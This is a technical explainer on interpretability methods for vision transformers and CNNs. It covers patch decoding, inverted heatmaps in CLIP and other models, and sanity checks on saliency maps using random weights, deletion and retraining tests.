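Cleaner maps and better features don't always go together. In a short trial of DINOv3's design, registers removed the high-norm patches, but the segmentation score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. By contrast, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that public DINOv2 models with registers were more accurate on ImageNet at every size, by 0.50 points for the small model, 0.38 for the base, 0.68 for the large and 0.39 for the giant. The small and base models had no obvious outliers to remove, so something else must explain at least their gains. The versions with and without registers come from separate training runs, which can differ by chance, as Jiang and colleagues point out for the large model.

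Whether trained registers make attention maps cleaner depends on the measure. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the registers lowered the attention map's overlap with object outlines from 38.3% to 33.9% but raised the share of correct pixels from 87.6% to 91.4%.

An attention map of a model with registers also omits the weight that the registers receive, because it shows only the weights on patches. Jiang and colleagues found that their added register drew the class token's attention away from the former outliers. If a register receives 0.6 of the weight and the patches share 0.4, rescaling the colours makes the heatmap look as if the patches had shared all of it. The register holds information about the whole image, and the map can't show which patches that information came from.

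Removing artefacts makes it easier to see what remains. Jiang and colleagues added a register to the image network of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the language model's attention to the image became much less cluttered. For a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned attention map highlighted the wrong place. This points to a possible error, but the paper doesn't report covering that part of the picture to see whether the answer changed.

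## Applying the classifier to single patches

A vision transformer's classifier normally receives one vector per image. Patch decoding applies it to each patch token separately and plots the score for a chosen class at the patch's position. Unlike a norm map or a plain attention map, the map depends on the class. The method takes one run of the network, with no gradients or extra training.

The idea comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020 for language models. It multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vectors into logits, the scores for each word before the softmax. The top-scoring words give a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied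 the method to images, with classes in place of words.

A language model predicts the next word at every position, so training applies its output matrix to every token, but training usually applies an image classifier only to the class token.

### What changes with a class token

If a network averages its patch tokens and then applies a linear classifier, the patch scores average exactly to the class score, just as in a class activation map. (Any final normalisation has to come before the averaging.) A class token has no such identity. Its last update adds up value vectors, which the attention layer computes from the patch tokens with a learned matrix $V$. Leaving out normalisation, the residual connection and the feed-forward network, the class score is

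$$s=\sum_i a_i\; w\cdot (V t_i),$$

where $t_i$ are the patch tokens entering the layer, $a_i$ the attention weights and $w$ the classifier's weights for the class. Patch decoding computes $w\cdot t_i$ instead, without $V$.

Suppose tokens have a single channel, with $w=1$ and $V=-1$. A dog patch has the value −4, a sky patch has the value 2, and each gets half the attention. The dog patch then adds 2 to the "dog" score and the sky patch subtracts 1, so the score is 1. Patch decoding gives −4 for the dog patch and 2 for the sky patch, so the heatmap is bright on the sky even though only the dog patch raised the score.

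There is still some reason to expect agreement, because the class token and the patch tokens pass through the same layers with the same weights. A layer that pushes the class token towards "dog" may do the same to the patch tokens, but how often this happens has to be measured.

### What single patches decode to

Vilas and colleagues measured the share of patch tokens in the last layer that gave the correct class the highest score. It was 60.7% in a base-sized transformer with 32×32-pixel patches, 67.0% in one with 16×16-pixel patches, and 72.6% in a deeper model. The share was lowest, at 52.1%, in a model that averages its patch tokens. It can be this low because training such a model only requires the average score to be right, and "dog" can have the highest average score even if half the patches score various other classes higher.

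*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports a similar result for single patches of the last layer. Applied to one patch, the classifier labelled 75.75% of validation images correctly on average, and 80.16% at the best patch position. The paper concludes that the last layer works like learned average pooling and leaves all tokens with roughly the same information. If so, a map of the last layer shows small differences between nearly equal scores, and rescaling the colours makes those differences look large.

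A patch's score can therefore depend little on the patch's own pixels. Vilas and colleagues tested this on the model with 32×32-pixel patches by preventing patch tokens from attending to one another. The share of patch tokens decoded correctly fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference, so the class information had come from other patches.

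The researchers also separated patches on the object from patches on the background. With the whole image present, 71.91% of object patches and 56.24% of background patches decoded to the correct class. When they removed the background patches, the figure for object patches fell to 44.70%. When they removed the object patches instead, 38.68% of background patches still decoded to the missing object's class. The likelier explanation is that the classifier has learned typical surroundings along with the object, though the shape of the gap may have hinted at the class.

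### Probes trained on each patch

A researcher can also train a new classifier on patch tokens instead of reusing the network's own. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the token at each position, using ten labelled ImageNet pictures per class. They compared a ResNet-50, a transformer that has a class token, and a transformer that averages its patch tokens.

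In the higher layers, single tokens from the ResNet and the averaging transformer classified images well. In the averaging transformer's last layer, one token did about as well as all of them pooled. Single patch tokens from the class-token model did poorly. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these tokens mainly represent their own part of the image, which makes it hard to classify the whole image from one of them. Consistent with this, when they compared the final tokens with each patch of the input image, interior tokens in the class-token model most resembled their own patches. This match was much weaker in the averaging transformer.

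This complicates heatmaps, because the patch scores are guaranteed to add up to the image's score only when the model averages its patch tokens, and those tokens are less local than the ones in a model with a class token.

The poor results for class-token models seem to conflict with those of Vilas and colleagues, who found that most patches in such models decode correctly. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. The models with poor results were trained on a different collection of photographs. Their probes were also trained on ten pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas Vilas and colleagues reused classifiers that had been fine-tuned together with their networks.

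A trained probe can find class information in any direction in which a token stores it, whereas patch decoding only finds information stored in the direction that the classifier uses for the class token. Decoding can therefore fail on a patch where a probe succeeds. For example, if dog patches always have the value −4 in the classifier's dog direction and other patches have 2, decoding gives the dog patches a lower dog score, but a probe can learn a negative weight.

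Vilas and colleagues argue that this freedom makes probes misleading. They removed patches in order of their probe scores and found that the scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision, even though in some layers the probes were more accurate than the reused classifier. They compared the probes with a map based on the gradient of the class token's decoded score with respect to the attention weights, which estimates how much the score would improve if the class token attended more to a patch. The result favours that gradient over trained probes, but it doesn't test the scores obtained by decoding each patch directly.

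### Aligned and inverted maps

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, asked whether patch scores are in fact higher on the object. For each image they averaged the scores for the true class over the patches on the object and over the patches on the background:

$$S_{\text{obj}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}s_i,\qquad S_{\text{bg}}=\frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i\notin M}s_i .$$

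Here $M$ is the set of patches with more than half their pixels on the object, and $M^c$ is the rest. A model's score $A$ is the share of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is larger than $S_{\text{bg}}$. The paper calls a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. These cut-offs divide the scale into three equal parts.

They used the second-to-last layer for most models, because the patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the class token. For DINOv2 they used the last layer, since its classifier receives the average of those patch tokens as well as the class token. The images came from PartImageNet++, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. The table shows some of the results, in percent, with each classifier's accuracy on the same images.

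| Network | Accuracy | Images with higher score on object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2 | 98.4 | aligned |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6 | 92.2 | aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6 | 63.5 | unexplainable |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 93.2 | 41.1 | unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | 92.4 | 6.4 | inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6 | 1.4 | inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | | 2.0 | inverted |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. CLIP has no fixed classes, so its score is the cosine similarity between a patch and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.)

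Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Accuracy doesn't predict the result. The sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, but its maps were inverted. Size alone doesn't predict it either, since DeiT-S/16 was inverted while a ViT of the same size, trained differently, scored 98.4%. Registers raised the share from 75.6% to 96.8% in the giant DINOv2 model but lowered it in the large one.

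Results can also differ between classes in ways that a model's overall figure doesn't show. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, animals were close to unexplainable and other classes were aligned. One layer earlier, animals were inverted and the other classes were unexplainable. A few good-looking maps of cars are therefore a poor reason to trust the same model's map of a cat.

Schaffer and colleagues checked two technical explanations. The first was the input to DINOv2's classifier, which takes both the class token and the average of the patch tokens. They had replaced the class token with each patch token and left the average unchanged. When they trained new classifiers that take only the class token, $A$ changed by at most 5.1 points and no model changed category. The second explanation was token length. They recomputed the scores of the four inverted classifiers as cosine similarities, which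 ignore length, and all four remained inverted.

Schaffer and colleagues' measure compares locations using one class's raw logit, so it has the same softmax ambiguity as a class activation map, which these checks don't address. Suppose an object patch scores −4 for "dog" and −6 for "cat", while a background patch scores −1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The object patch decodes as a dog and the background patch as a cat, but the "dog" map is brighter on the background. An inverted map by this measure therefore doesn't prove that the object's patches decode to the wrong class. Vilas and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the classes at each patch.

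All 41 models trained to match images with text were inverted. Their loss uses a softmax to compare each image with every caption in the batch, which may well contribute to the inversion but isn't necessary for it. Schaffer and colleagues trained a model with a class token using SigLIP, which replaces the softmax with an independent yes-or-no decision for each pair. This model was also inverted, but its $A$ of 22.5% was the highest of all the image-text models. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on the same collection for about as long, scored 5.7%.

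### The same task with different outcomes

To find out what decides the outcome, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial 20×20-pixel images. Each image contained an 8×8 object at a random position in random noise. The noise was independent of the class, so no class had typical surroundings that could serve as evidence for it.

They trained 198 classifiers and 243 image-text models, 11 of which failed to converge. The maps depended most on how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied more than the object and inverted maps when it varied less, and showed no tendency either way when the two were similar. Image-text models tended to produce inverted maps when either varied much more than the other, and aligned maps when the two were similar. Training to match images with text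 therefore doesn't always produce inversion.

These were only tendencies. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds, and in one image-text setting each run fell into a different one of the three categories. The models in each setting performed about equally well, so poor training can't explain the differences.

Models that differ only in their random seed are the paper's best evidence that architecture, task and data together don't determine whether a map is aligned. The other trends are harder to apply to photographs. Real backgrounds aren't independent noise, and results from the tiny models don't clearly explain why every large image-text model tested is inverted while most large classifiers are aligned.

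### One optimal rule, several maps

The paper also proves that inversion need not cost any accuracy. The proof constructs a one-layer transformer by hand.

The "image" is a row of $N$ numbers. One of them, at a random position, is the object, drawn from a bell curve that depends on the class. The others are background, drawn from a bell curve that is the same for all classes. For each position $n$ and class $k$, let $e_{k,n}$ be the evidence that the number there is an object of class $k$. It is proportional to how much likelier the number is under that class than as background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over positions, and its logit for class $k$ is

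$$\log\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_{k,n}\Big)+\beta_k ,$$

where $\beta_k$ accounts for how common the class is and for a constant factor.

The transformer computes this in three steps.

1. It turns each number into a token $(1, e_{1,n},\dots,e_{K,n})$, with one channel of evidence for each of the $K$ classes. The class token starts as $(1,0,\dots,0)$.
2. The attention layer compares tokens only by their first entry, which is always 1, so every token gets the same weight. The value matrix is scaled so that the layer adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all tokens to each token, where $\alpha$ is a number chosen in advance.
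3. The classifier divides each evidence channel by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_k$.

Write $v_k$ for the total evidence for class $k$. The class token started with no evidence, so it now contains $\alpha v_k$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $v_k$. The class logit is optimal and doesn't depend on $\alpha$. A patch token started with its own evidence, so it contains $e_{k,n}+\alpha v_k$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives

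$$\frac{e_{k,n}}{\alpha}+v_k .$$

The table shows this value, before the logarithm, for an object with evidence 8 and three background positions with evidence 2, 1 and 1.

| | Evidence | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 8 | 20 | 4 | 12.08 |
| Background | 2 | 14 | 10 | 12.02 |
| Background | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12.01 |
| Background | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12.01 |
| Class token | | 12 | 12 | 12 |

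All three networks give the same answer, but the object is the brightest position when $\alpha=1$ and the darkest when $\alpha=-1$. With $\alpha=-1$, each position's value is the evidence at all the other positions, so the position with the most evidence has the lowest value.

A single image can go the other way, because a background number may happen to resemble the class more than the object does. The theorem therefore concerns the average over images. Take any two numbers, one with more evidence than the other. It is likelier that the one with more evidence is the object than the reverse, and swapping them flips the sign of the score difference. Averaged over all pairs, the object's score is higher than the background's for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. (Between −1 and 0, the logarithm may receive a negative number.)

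As $\alpha$ grows, all the patch scores approach the same value, and Schaffer and colleagues treat this as the unexplainable case. But it differs from the category they call unexplainable in their measurements. Without the logarithm, the object has the higher score in the same images when $\alpha$ is 100 as when it is 1, so $A$ doesn't change. Rescaling each map to its own range would also make the two heatmaps identical.

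The proof refutes the claim that an optimal transformer must have aligned maps, and one counterexample is enough for that. It can't say how often training produces such a network. Several features of the construction are also unlike a real vision transformer:

- The tokens contain ready-made evidence for every class, whereas a vision transformer starts from a linear map of the pixels.
- It needs one more channel than there are classes. For ImageNet that would be 1,001, and a base-sized vision transformer has 768.
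- Its classifier includes a logarithm. Without it, the network still picks the same class and the maps can still be aligned or inverted, but the probabilities are no longer exact.
- The decoded patch tokens come from the last layer, where nothing reads them, so the training loss has no direct hold on them.

The last difference is the most serious, since it is unsurprising that unused tokens can contain anything. In the paper's measurements, the last layer of every class-token model in the main comparison fell into the same category as the layer before it, whose patch tokens do affect the output. This makes the toy model more relevant, but the theorem doesn't cover those earlier tokens.

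### Repairing CLIP's maps

Other researchers regard inverted maps as a defect to correct. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found inversion in five CLIP models, including two ResNet-based models that use an attention layer for pooling. They traced the problem to attention in the last layer. Much of the attention weight for patches on an object went to the background, so the outputs for those patches described the wrong region.

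The repair computes the attention weights by comparing value vectors with each other, instead of queries with keys:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(c\,QK^{\top})\,V\quad\longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{softmax}(c\,VV^{\top})\,V .$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $c$ is a scaling factor. Similar patches have similar value vectors, so a dog patch now averages mostly over itself and other dog patches. The learned weights don't change.

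Li and colleagues measured contrast by rescaling each map to 0 to 100 and subtracting its average over the background from its average over the object. On the PASCAL Context photographs, CLIP-B/16 scored −16.73. Replacing the attention in only the last layer raised the score to 29.13. Replacing it in several layers gave −7.73, because each altered layer disturbed the input of the next. The full method therefore leaves the original network running and collects the altered attention outputs on a second path, without the feed-forward networks. It also subtracts what the maps for different texts have in common, since even an empty text produced many of the same stray bright spots. Together, these changes raised the score to 34.32.

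An earlier, much simpler repair, from *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), inverts the map's values by subtracting them from 1. The table compares the two repairs on CLIP-B/16, using Li and colleagues' results. Overlap is measured against the objects' true outlines, in percent.

| | ImageNet overlap | ImageNet contrast | PASCAL VOC overlap | PASCAL VOC contrast |
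|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 27.87 | −18.84 | 17.36 | −19.86 |
| Reversed map | 48.00 | 16.14 | 37.36 | 18.51 |
| Altered attention | 62.41 | 36.50 | 55.78 | 41.64 |

Reversing the map recovers more than half of the gain in overlap on both collections. An inverted map evidently contains much information about where the object is, and a model with $A$ near 2% separates objects from background far more reliably than one near 50%. The altered attention does better still. Without any training, it segmented PASCAL Context with an overlap of 29.3%, compared with 24.7% for the best other method in the comparison, which requires training.

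Later methods such as SCLIP also change CLIP's attention to get better local features. Schaffer and colleagues object that all this work assumes that CLIP's patches *should* be aligned. CLIP is trained only to match whole images with texts, so they argue that an inverted map may be a by-product of the task rather than a fault. This is a fair objection to calling the network defective, but it doesn't apply to altering the attention in order to segment images.

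Their measurements also show that misdirected attention in the last layer can't be the whole cause, because CLIP-B/16 was already inverted before that layer, with $A$ at 2.0%, and was slightly less so after it, at 14.3%. The value matrix may be part of the explanation. In the one-channel example, the dog patch looked wrong when decoded directly but supported "dog" once it had passed through $V$. The altered attention sends each patch's own information through the last layer's value matrix, as happens when patches reach the class token. This would explain why changing one layer can correct the inverted map, though neither paper tests it.

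Even a well-aligned repaired map is a limited explanation of CLIP, because CLIP uses the original attention, not the second path, when it matches a whole image with a text. The repaired map shows where information about the text can be recovered with CLIP's own weights, but the match may have depended on other places.

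## Tests with random weights and deleted pixels

A map can look convincing and still misrepresent what a network uses, so researchers need tests that don't depend on its appearance. They mostly either randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes, or delete the pixels where the map is bright and check whether the network's output changes.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a method produces the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map can't reveal anything the network learned. They replaced the weights in a trained network's top layer with random numbers and produced the map again. They then repeated this for each layer below, until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps.

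After each step they compared the new map with the original using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the signed values, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the averages and variation of small windows
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of the map

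Comparing a real gradient map with random noise gave values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

| Method | How it draws the map | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Channels weighted by gradients | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Stayed the same |
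| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two | Stayed the same |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, outlines stayed |
| Integrated gradients | Like gradient × input, averaged between a blank image and the real one | Signs changed, outlines stayed |

Whether the last two methods pass depends on whether their maps show signed or absolute values. The correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of their absolute values did not, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks had been randomised. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the similarity measure. Its structural similarity on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the scale, as did that of the two methods that failed.

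Gradient × input preserves the outlines of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, because the background pixels are zero. Zero times any gradient is zero, so the digit appears in the map whatever the network has learned. Edges can also survive because, in a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a sort of edge drawing.

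In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images, although they did no better than chance on new images. They compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so its maps could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

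Neither test included channel-averaged maps, but part of the result follows from their formula. A channel-averaged map doesn't use the classifier, so randomising the last layer of a ResNet doesn't change it. The map can change only once the randomisation reaches the layers that compute the feature grid.

### What the randomisation tests can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of a random-weights test can depend on the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. The map of a random network may highlight it too, even if the method is not at fault.

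They built tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, while the random networks' maps covered both objects.

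So guided backpropagation does respond to training on some tasks, and the original test doesn't justify discarding it altogether. But the objection doesn't make the maps that failed any more informative. Adebayo and colleagues also used guided backpropagation to map a hand X-ray, once with a network trained to estimate age from bones and once with the same network given random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so someone looking at the first couldn't tell whether the network had learned anything about bones.

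In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that noisy maps get the best scores. For windows *A* and *B* from two maps, structural similarity multiplies a fraction that compares their averages by one that compares their variation:

$$\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)+\varepsilon}{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)+\varepsilon},$$

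where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If a method returns fresh noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so, apart from the constant, is the similarity. Such a method looks extremely sensitive to the network's weights, although its maps contain no information about them.

Binder and colleagues also show that a good map should keep some of its structure when the layers above it become random. Suppose a layer has two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. The next layer multiplies them by random weights that average zero. If the first group's weighted sum is positive, the second group's has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Large activations therefore tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them are, and a faithful map has to reflect that.

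Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. When the researchers randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The maps hardly changed either, as they should if the network still does nearly the same thing.

These arguments explain why the two kinds of test can disagree. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 image regions ranked highest in each map, one by one, and recorded the drop in the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the gradient methods that had beaten it under randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can check whether the weights affect the map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

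### An untrained network that finds objects

In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) made the most important comparison for channel-averaged maps. They applied Wei and colleagues' channel sums, with the same threshold and overlap rule, to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and to one with random weights. The table gives the percentage of objects located, averaged over three runs for the random networks.

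| Map | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel sum, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Channel sum, ViT-Base | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| Class activation map, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

A box around the entire image locates 38.8% of the ImageNet objects and 19.1% of the birds. The untrained ResNet-50 achieved 72% of the trained network's gain over this baseline on ImageNet and 88% on birds. Training made much more difference to the class activation map, which uses the classifier's weights, and to the vision transformer.

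Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects and that ReLU is more likely to switch off regions without texture. Summing the channels would then give the background a low value. To test this, they replaced ReLU in the untrained ResNet-50 with the sigmoid function, which levels off at high values. The share of birds located fell from 41.8% to 22.6%. Keeping only the first stage of the network also reduced the share, to 30.5%.

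But softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero, raised the share to 51.6%, so switching locations off completely is evidently not necessary. It may be enough to shrink negative inputs and let positive ones grow without limit.

Zero padding at the image border may contribute too. A filter there multiplies some of its random weights by zeros, so its sums tend to be smaller than those in the middle. An untrained network's map would then be somewhat brighter in the middle, where photographers tend to put the subject. A centred box would have been a useful baseline, but the paper's simple baseline is a box around the whole image.

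The size of the effect also depends on the network and the procedure. An untrained VGG-16 located 33.5% of birds, less than half the share that Wei and colleagues located with a trained VGG-16 and their largest-group step, so training can add a lot. Even so, a channel-averaged map that highlights the object is weak evidence that the network has learned anything, because untrained networks often produce such maps too.

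### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test asks whether the output depends on the highlighted regions. *RISE* (2018) defines the usual version, which works as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the chosen class.
2. Rank the pixels or patches by their values on the map.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few, for example with grey, and run the network again.
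4. Repeat until nothing of the original image remains.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. Suppose an image has four equal regions, and removing them in the map's order takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area is 0.25. If a random order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.425, so the map highlights regions that matter to the network.

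An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area under the curve is good. Different maps do well on the two tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which it computed its own maps, and finer grids improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Sharp maps do well on deletion because the first few deletions need to lower the network's score quickly. Insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore more of the context that a network needs to recognise an object on a black background. *Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion, because its first steps stay close to the real image.

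Researchers can also use deletion to compare networks, but the result is harder to interpret. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, train one vision transformer to classify birds and another to caption them, then fine-tune both as classifiers. They remove image patches in steps of 5% and fill the gaps with the median colour of the training images. The caption-trained network was more sensitive to losing the highlighted patches. This could mean that its maps are better, or only that it copes less well with missing patches of any kind. Removing random patches from the images given to both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

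### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Grey patches are rare in photographs, so the probability may fall because the altered image is unlike anything the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but one trained from scratch on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

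They therefore proposed Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. For each method of ranking pixels, ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones couldn't replace. They trained five networks for each combination of 18 ranking methods, five levels of deletion and three collections of photographs.

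Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Averaging the squared maps of many noisy copies of an image did far better, as did taking the variance of those maps.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it tests a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. If the original network recognised dogs by their heads alone, a perfect map would highlight only heads, but a new network trained with the heads deleted could learn to use tails and lose little accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant information and recommend watching for sudden drops in accuracy as more pixels are deleted.

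Tests that retrain the network also give smooth maps better scores. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 ranked Grad-CAM slightly above the paper's own method, which draws more detailed maps. Smoothing the detailed maps made the two methods' scores similar. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) object more generally that blurring a finished map often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring can't add information about the network.

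A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their surroundings, but not a large missing block. Deleting pixels according to a map enlarged from a 7×7 grid always removes blocks, so comparing the result with randomly scattered deletions gives the map an unfair advantage.

The shape or position of the deleted region can also reveal the answer. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and deleting the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object. A retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that such leakage strongly affects results with popular methods.

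Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each hole with linear estimates plus some noise, which makes the hole's outline hard to detect. They found that this let them skip the retraining without changing the results much, saving up to 99% of the computation. Like plain deletion, ROAD tests the original network, but on less unusual images. Some bias remains, since Song and colleagues found that blurry maps have an advantage under ROAD too.

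### How the choices affect a medical test

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) measured how much the deletion method matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a value that was darker than any in the scans ("black"), brighter than any in the scans ("white") or equal to the darkest in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevented the transformer from attending to the removed patches. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by the gradients of a class score.

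| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map is only barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. The black patches probably disrupt the network so much that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, all three maps are clearly better than random.

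Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the deleted pixels. This slightly overstates the effect on the top two methods, which swap places but differ by no more than 0.01, well within the margins of error. The gap between removing pixels according to a map and removing them at random varies much more.

A map's score also depends on whether the map is made for a specific class. The researchers made class-blind versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The class token's last-layer attention, which is also class-blind, scored 0.407. A test that compares an attention map with an ordinary Grad-CAM map therefore partly measures the benefit of using class information.

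Poolpol and colleagues note that a result can also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one, though they didn't vary either. The choice of class would matter here because the classifier was right only 57% of the time. For the other 43% of scans, a map of the predicted class explains a mistake, and its deletion curve should track the probability of that class.

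### Small changes to the picture

A map that passes a deletion test on one picture may still change when the picture barely does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, and separately Dombrowski and colleagues, showed that tiny changes designed to alter an image's map can do so without being perceptible or changing the network's answer.

Gradient maps are vulnerable to small changes in the image because a gradient can jump where the score is continuous. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two pixel values, 1.00 and 0.99. The gradient map puts all the weight on the first pixel. If the second rises to 1.01, the score rises by only 1%, but the map now puts all the weight on the second. Both maps are correct for their own images, but the jump is a good reason not to read much into a single gradient map.

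A different weakness of channel-averaged maps is that they can change when the score does not. In the toy grid, the "dog" score depends only on channel 2. If a change to the pixels lowered channel 1 at *c* from 6 to 1 and affected nothing else, the brightest location would move from *c* to *a*, but the score would stay the same. Real pixels affect many channels at once, so finding such a change would take some searching.

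### A check for a channel-averaged map

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) combines weight randomisation with deletion and insertion to check Grad-CAM maps of a network that recognises hand signs. A similar combination works for a channel-averaged map, if the deletion step has suitable controls. For a ResNet-50 with a 7×7 grid, a reader could mark the ten brightest cells, about a fifth of the image, in the map of each of 200 photographs.

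1. **Random weights.** Reset the network's weights, draw the maps again, and repeat with a few different seeds. If the ten brightest cells cover the object about as well as before, the overlap can't be credited to training.
2. **Centre of the image.** Replace the map's ten cells with ten in the middle of the grid. If these cover the object equally well, the map may only be reflecting where photographers put their subjects.
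3. **Deletion.** Blur the pixels under the ten brightest cells, run the trained network again, and record how far the embedding moves, for example as one minus its cosine similarity to the original. Do the same for the central cells and for 19 random regions of the same size and shape. Marked regions borrowed from other photographs' maps work well, because they are about as blocky and as central as the region being tested.

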